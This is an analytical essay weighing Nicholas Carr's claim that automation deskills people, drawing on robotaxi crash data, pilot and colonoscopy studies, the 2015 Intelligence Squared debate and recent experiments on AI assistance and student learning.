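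The most independent safety figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), IIHS found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo's own figures, which cover about 271 million miles up to June 2026, look better still. The company calculates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That is 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes where about 58 were expected. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury. That leaves roughly 185, though the count includes crashes that were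 somebody else's fault.

The comparison closest to the dispute between Urmson and Sarter uses insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. When the researchers compared Waymo only with the latest human-driven cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions hardly changed, at 86 and 90 per cent. So people driving cars with these systems still had many more claims than software driving alone, though the comparison doesn't show how often they had the systems switched on.

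The size of the advantage depends on which crashes are counted and where. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison by Kusano and colleagues, over 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate was 80 per cent lower for crashes with injuries but only 55 per cent lower for crashes reported to the police. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception to the good IIHS results. Hughes (2026) warns in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Enrico reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) that Waymo's total crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, even though its rate per mile fell.

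None of these doubts looks big enough to reverse the result. In the cities where Waymo operates, Urmson's answer to the practical worry has worked. The system still includes people, since Waymo employs staff who can advise a car remotely when its software can't interpret a situation, a little like the people in Haldar's flight centre. But nobody on board has to stay in practice at driving. Carr's practical argument now applies only to the halfway stage, in which a driver supervises software that does most of the driving, and Urmson agreed with him about that.

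### Pilots and doctors

Airliners still have pilots, and doctors still examine patients, so in those jobs the halfway stage is the normal one.

Airbus has traditionally given its software more power to overrule the pilot than Boeing has, so comparing the two provides a rough test of how to manage automation. The reviewer of Carr's book in MIT Technology Review notes that the two makers' safety records are nearly identical, and thinks Carr's real complaint is about how an automated life feels. The similar records count against both the expectation that a more human-centred cockpit would save lives and the view that pilots would be safer with less authority. On that evidence, a manufacturer could leave more to the pilot without making flying less safe.

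Stephen Casner's simulator study supports Carr more directly. The pilots had trouble with thinking tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Casner and his colleagues suggested that how well pilots keep these skills may depend on how actively they follow what the automation is doing. If so, Carr's remedy of keeping pilots engaged probably addresses the problem better than telling them to fly by hand more often.

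Carr's evidence from medicine was mostly interviews and opinions, but a later study measured doctors' performance. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths during bowel examinations. It compares examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards.

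This is close to what Carr predicted, and the study involved working experts and real patients. But it was observational, so the patients examined without the software after it became available may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's prompts, a lapse of attention that might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

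An engineer would reply that the software should stay on. That would solve part of the problem, since trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with such software than without it. But the software can mark only what the camera shows, and the doctor still steers the camera. If doctors search less carefully because they trust the software, they may miss growths that never appear on camera.

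### Expert judgement

Carr also wanted to keep experts in charge because deskilling, he told Computerworld, cuts off talents "that computers simply can't replicate". He listed creative, conceptual and critical thinking, and the ability to evaluate one's own work while doing it, and said computers probably wouldn't manage these for a long time.

Carr was not consistent about this. Ten days later, he opened an essay in The Wall Street Journal by saying that computers make subtle judgements and "can replicate many of our most prized intellectual talents". The two statements are compatible if the talents on his list are among the exceptions. He needed both to argue that people were becoming dependent on machines because the machines were capable, and that this dependence was dangerous because they were limited.

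In the *Guardian* essay, Carr explained why he expected the limits to last. He attributed them to computers' "lack of being" rather than a lack of speed, and so disagreed with optimists who said that faster machines would soon overcome them. He quoted the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who called even the best systems "idiot-savants", hopeless outside their speciality. People can make sense of unfamiliar things because they are alive and aware of their surroundings, Carr wrote, and they would not lose that advantage "anytime soon".

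Twelve years later this looks wrong for a large part of expert work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He guided the approach at first, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations. It got 49 right and in several cases exposed errors in the human solutions, which is hard to distinguish from the critical thinking on Carr's list. In software, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports that the best public models succeed about half the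 time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

These are general-purpose models, so Levesque's description no longer fits. And unless such models are alive, being alive turned out not to be necessary.

The test is incomplete. Proofs can be checked, and so can the answers to most of these physics and software tasks, but Carr's favourite expert was the experienced doctor who grasps the intricacies of a patient's condition, where there is often no known answer to check against. Even in programming, Decrypt (2026) reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

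Even so, the results remove one of Carr's reasons for keeping experts in charge. He wanted them to keep practising their skills because they could handle problems that the software couldn't. That reason no longer applies where the software copes better than the experts do, as is now the case for Waymo's passengers.

They also greatly broaden his worry about skill. Haldar gave a good reply to it in his 2014 post on pilots. If software takes over 90 per cent of a pilot's actions, the pilot has the same hours to fill and a tenth of the work. Programmers also automated many of their old tasks, but they moved on to bigger problems, so they stayed busy and kept learning. In an earlier post, Haldar wrote that the best programmers he had seen used every tool available but understood the tools well enough to do without them. Carr partly agreed. He told Computerworld that automating what a programmer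 has already mastered frees her for harder problems, but that automation is harmful when the software does the hard part before she has learned it.

That reply assumed the bigger problems would be left for people. When a model can also take on a day's worth of programming or a research calculation, a programmer may have to choose to do the hard part herself even though the machine would be quicker. She might do so for the satisfaction, as people still play chess against each other, but her employer has much less reason to pay for it.

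## The objection that tools make people smarter

The first replies to Carr's "Automation Makes Us Dumb" were jokes, which Michael Sacasas collected on his blog, The Frailest Thing. Joshua Gans, who also made the jibe about the dishwasher, tweeted that he assumed Carr had written the essay on a typewriter. Marc Andreessen called Carr "very brave to admit technology has turned his analytical thinking skills to mush". One person replying to Andreessen called the essay a "Luddite screed", and another said that by Carr's reasoning the steam engine should have made everyone a weakling.

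Sacasas thought the critics had read little more than the headline and missed Carr's remedy, which refutes the charge of Luddism. Carr told Shank that month that he was "pretty much immune" to such charges and that screaming "Luddite" is easier than thinking. In the book he even defended the original Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *New Tools Quotes*, he says the real sentimental fallacy is to assume that a new tool always suits people better than an old one.

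The dishwasher joke is harder to dismiss. People who have owned a dishwasher for twenty years are probably a little worse at washing up, and they don't mind. Everyone gives up some skills for convenience, so Carr needs a way to tell which losses matter, as well as evidence that software wears skills away.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Carr told Porchlight Books that people should ask whether each new tool will enrich or impoverish their lives. This test is loose and mostly restates the problem, since two people can give opposite answers about the same satnav.

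Carr is more specific in the book's last chapter, which he adapted for his blog in 2020 as *The love that lays the swale in rows*. He uses the example of the scythe in Robert Frost's poem "Mowing", whose long handle lets a farmer cut grass standing up, with both hands and the full strength of his torso. The farmer cuts more hay, but he also develops a skill and gets to know the field. Carr thinks the best tools develop a talent in this way, while automated systems "ask so little of us" that nobody improves by using them. The New Atlantis cites a more everyday example from the book. Early spell checkers taught writers a little spelling by highlighting each mistake and leaving them to deal with it, whereas writers learn nothing from autocorrect because it fixes the word silently.

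This test is usable, but a dishwasher fails it as badly as autocorrect does. The reviewer in MIT Technology Review found a different problem. Carr prefers paper maps to GPS because they exercise a person's sense of direction, but mapmakers also want to get people to their destination with as little hassle as possible. Most tools exercise some skills and save people from using others, and the test doesn't specify how much a tool can do for people before it fails.

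Carr told Computerworld that automation can limit people's mastery, because they stop practising the fundamentals that the next level requires. His remark suggests a better test, which is whether other skills depend on the one being lost. Many skills depend on arithmetic, but very few depend on washing up. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* adds a second consideration by separating tools that work without oversight, such as cash machines and dishwashers, from tools that people work with. A pilot may have to take over from an autopilot, but nobody has to take over from a dishwasher. The dishwasher is harmless because it meets neither condition, while most of Carr's examples meet at least one. In public, though, he usually relied on the looser question.

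Others have found the line hard to draw too. In 2025 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah wrote "The Age of De-Skilling" for *The Atlantic* (Political Emails reproduces the opening). He takes the worry seriously, and says that children who have a chatbot summarise *Twelfth Night* may never learn to wrestle with Shakespeare. But he concludes, in a line quoted by Bownds (2025), that the one skill people must not lose is "knowing which of them matter". That is true, but readers still need a way to tell which skills those are.

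A more ambitious form of the objection is that giving up small skills makes people better at important ones. The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of operations people can perform without thinking about them. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number and should be saved for decisive moments. John Danaher, an academic who writes on the ethics of technology, set this argument against Carr's in a June 2015 post for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. He takes Carr to have two replies: people may spend the saved effort on other trivial things, and machines may take over the important thinking as well.

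Danaher accepted the experiments Carr cites but didn't think they were enough to support Carr's conclusion. The damage might be confined to the task the software performs. Players who lean on software to solve a river-crossing puzzle may get worse only at river-crossing puzzles, which would hardly matter. He also noted that learning is itself a kind of automation. New drivers have to think about every movement until practice makes it automatic. If a routine can run unattended in a person's head, it isn't obvious why it would be worse for it to run in a machine.

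### The debate in New York

Carr faced this objection in a debate before an audience in New York on 13 May 2015. The motion, set by Intelligence Squared U.S., which stages debates for radio, was "Smart technology is making us dumb". Carr argued for it with Andrew Keen, an entrepreneur who wrote *The Internet Is Not the Answer*. Their opponents were Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist and vice president at the chipmaker Intel, and David Weinberger, a senior researcher at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society. The transcript is available as Open to Debate's *Smart Technology Is Making Us Dumb* (2015).

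Carr opened with distraction, the theme of *The Shallows*, and did not mention automation. He said the average smartphone owner looks at the phone about 150 times a day, or once every six waking minutes. Working memory, which is what a person is conscious of at a given moment, holds only two to four pieces of information. To become knowledge, a piece has to move into long-term memory and connect with what the person already knows, and that takes attention. Each new message pushes out the last one before this can happen, so people gather more information but turn less of it into knowledge.

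Interruption is a different mechanism from the one in *The Glass Cage*. Someone who reads with a buzzing phone on the desk is still doing the mental work, only badly, whereas a pilot on autopilot has stopped doing it. Evidence that interruptions harm memory therefore does little to show that automation harms skill.

Weinberger replied that people don't think only in their heads. He took this from the philosopher Andy Clark, who proposed the theory of the "extended mind" with David Chalmers in the late 1990s (Weinberger, 2016). A mathematician thinks with chalk on a blackboard, and an architect thinks with models in her hands. A meteorologist with data from sensors around the world is much smarter than one with a weather vane. When the tools change radically, so does the way people think, and Weinberger suggested that they mistake this change for a decline. Zimmer (2009) had already used this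 argument in *How Google Is Making Us Smarter* against Carr's *Atlantic* article on Google.

If Weinberger is right, judging people by what they can do without their tools is as unfair as testing a mathematician without a blackboard. But this does not fully answer Carr, who agrees that tools can become part of a person. In the chapter on the scythe, he writes that an accomplished mower's hands and scythe "become one thing", and he quotes Charles Lindbergh, who said that "we" had made his Atlantic flight, meaning himself and the plane. Chalk and models are tools of this kind, because they do nothing until somebody thinks with them. Carr objects to software that does the thinking and delivers the result. It is much less clear that such a result, like an answer copied from a neighbour, belongs to the user's mind.

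Bell's case was more practical. Governments in Africa and India sent health warnings by text message, and Australia's volunteer fire services used an app to tell people when a bush fire was near. Indigenous Australians used digitised newspapers to support their claims to land. In South Carolina, Feidin Santana had filmed a policeman shooting a man, and the video drove a national argument about race and violence. These examples show that phones are useful, which Carr didn't dispute. Bell made a better point when she suspected that the word "dumb" concealed a judgement about which conversations are worth having. Carr's complaint that people mostly use the internet to share silly videos is at least partly about taste.

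The main evidence Carr offered in the exchanges was a Stanford study in which heavy multitaskers did worse than light ones on all six tests of cognitive function. The researchers compared people who already had these habits, so the result may reflect a tendency of easily distracted people to multitask more. Bell did not dispute the result, but said that more data had overturned some of the first studies of the internet's social effects.

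Automation came up only near the end of the audience questions, when someone asked about parents who use apps to fill gaps in their knowledge. Carr said nothing beats Google for a well-defined question but that deep intelligence lies in knowing which big questions to ask. Bell replied that forming a good question already takes intelligence. Carr then cited a Google search engineer who had said that people's queries got lazier as the search engine got better, and he called this automation complacency. Weinberger said people now typed whole questions because whole questions now worked. They had lost the skill of guessing which keywords would work, but hardly anyone has a reason to miss it.

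Weinberger also accused Carr of repeating a mistake of Socrates, who worries in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will ruin people's memories. Weinberger agreed with Socrates about memory, and invited anyone who could recite the *Iliad* to stand up. But he said Socrates was wrong about the effect of literacy, because "we remember so much more as a species". Carr was asking what happens in one person's head, while Weinberger was asking what people know collectively. The "us" in the motion could refer to either, and individuals could be getting worse at remembering and concentrating while humanity learns more than ever.

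The last questioner had visited Cuba, where few people had the technology, and said she had heard no special wisdom in the bars there. Weinberger asked Carr how Cuba, or anyone in the room, could get the benefits without the harm. Carr said people should use the technology less, and then the moderator ended the round. In the book, Carr gives a better answer, which is to design software that keeps people practising.

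Carr finally made the book's argument in his two-minute closing statement, using the examples of pilots, doctors, accountants and the Dutch experiments. He said that as the software in those experiments got smarter, "the people got dumber", though the experiments had not measured intelligence. He ended by quoting the phrase "Sharp tools, dull minds" from a top Google engineer, the programmer Vivek Haldar. Haldar was hardly an independent source, because he wrote *Sharp tools dull minds* in response to Carr's own *Atlantic* essay. He also said in it that Carr's writing left him "violently agreeing and disagreeing at the same time". Only Bell spoke after Carr, and she didn't discuss his examples, so nobody challenged this part of his case.

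The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more percentage points would win.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the motion | 37% | 47% | +10 |
| Against | 33% | 43% | +10 |
| Undecided | 30% | 10% | −20 |

Both sides gained ten points, so the result was a tie, the first in the series according to KGOU, a public radio station. Carr's side finished four points ahead, the same lead it had started with. The vote shows very little else, because the totals don't indicate who changed their minds and people who buy tickets to a debate are not a sample of the public. The audience was also voting on smartphones and social media far more than on automation.

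### Chatbots and learning

Ten years later, chatbots gave Carr an example that suited his theory better, because they can do a student's homework, while a smartphone interrupts it. He made the case in an essay called "The Myth of Automated Learning". The web designer Jim Nielsen (2025) quotes its main passages in a piece with the same title.

Carr argues that the value of a college paper lies in the work of reading the sources critically, putting the evidence together and forming an argument. The paper itself is only a proxy by which the teacher judges whether the student did that work, and the student can throw it away once it has been graded. A student with a chatbot can hand in the paper without doing the work. With generative AI, Carr writes, "a B student can produce A work while turning into a C student". He therefore thinks the threat to learning is a more serious problem than cheating.

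Carr had made the same argument about the scythe, writing of Frost's farmer that the mowing matters more than the hay, and he had told Shank in 2014 that "learning requires inefficiency". But these students never acquire the skill, whereas a pilot loses one he once had. This difference strengthens Carr's position, because his best laboratory evidence, the Dutch puzzle experiment, was about beginners. The dishwasher joke also no longer applies, because teachers set essays so that students will practise, while people wash dishes to get them clean.

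His other recent essays, which Nielsen also excerpts, are more about culture than skill. In "The Erasive Age" he argues that people who let AI structure their thoughts and words become complicit in erasing culture and themselves. "Is AI the Paperclip?" reworks the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story about a machine that turns the world into paperclips into a fable about people using up the world's resources to make AI. In "Against Compression" he says that what the industry calls general intelligence is only the ability to find patterns and rules, and leaves out imagination and critical thinking. That is close to his 2014 list of human talents, which has held up poorly.

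Researchers have since tested his claim about students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises the largest experiment, in which Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned roughly 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or with no access. The students with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice. In the exam, which everyone took without help, they did 17 per cent worse than the others, much like the B student Carr described.

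Shorter experiments support the same conclusion. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. The researchers randomly gave 191 of them an AI assistant that would supply a solution to anyone who typed "answer?". They later compared the two groups on identical problems without the assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts the harm to unassisted performance across all the trials, with 1,222 participants, at about 0.42 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had no AI would outscore about two-thirds of those who had it.

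For writing, the evidence supports only half of Carr's claim. The same review describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues, with 117 participants, in which ChatGPT significantly improved essays but made no detectable difference to how much people learned. This supports Carr's point that the essay becomes a worse proxy for learning, but not that the writers become C students. With so few participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on learning in either direction.

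Most of these tests came soon after the AI help ended, so they can't show whether the harm lasts. One exception is Barcaui's study, also in the review, of 120 people who studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored eleven percentage points lower. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that experiments so far have not established lasting skill loss, and cites one by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss of skill.

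*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) also found no reliable gain or loss on average, in a board game. People who had played with AI rated their success in the unassisted round higher than the comparison group rated theirs, but they had not reliably played better. Carr had mentioned a similar illusion in the New York debate, when he said that people who google a lot confuse what is on Google with what is in their heads.

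How people use the AI seems to matter as much as whether they have it. In the fraction and related trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who put in more independent effort during that period improved more. People in these studies chose how to use the help, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. The mathematics experiment avoids that problem because Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of the chatbot that acted as a tutor, and it largely removed the harm. This result is good evidence for the distinction Carr drew in 2014 between a spell checker that teaches and an autocorrect that doesn't.

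Weinberger could still object that all these researchers took the tool away before measuring anything. For some people, that is a good objection. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about it. If they will always have the AI at work, the lower score may matter no more than forgetting which keywords worked best in Google, unless they have to check what the AI writes. The objection is much less convincing for a student learning fractions, because later mathematics builds on them, and a student who can't follow the steps will have trouble telling whether the chatbot has answered the right question.
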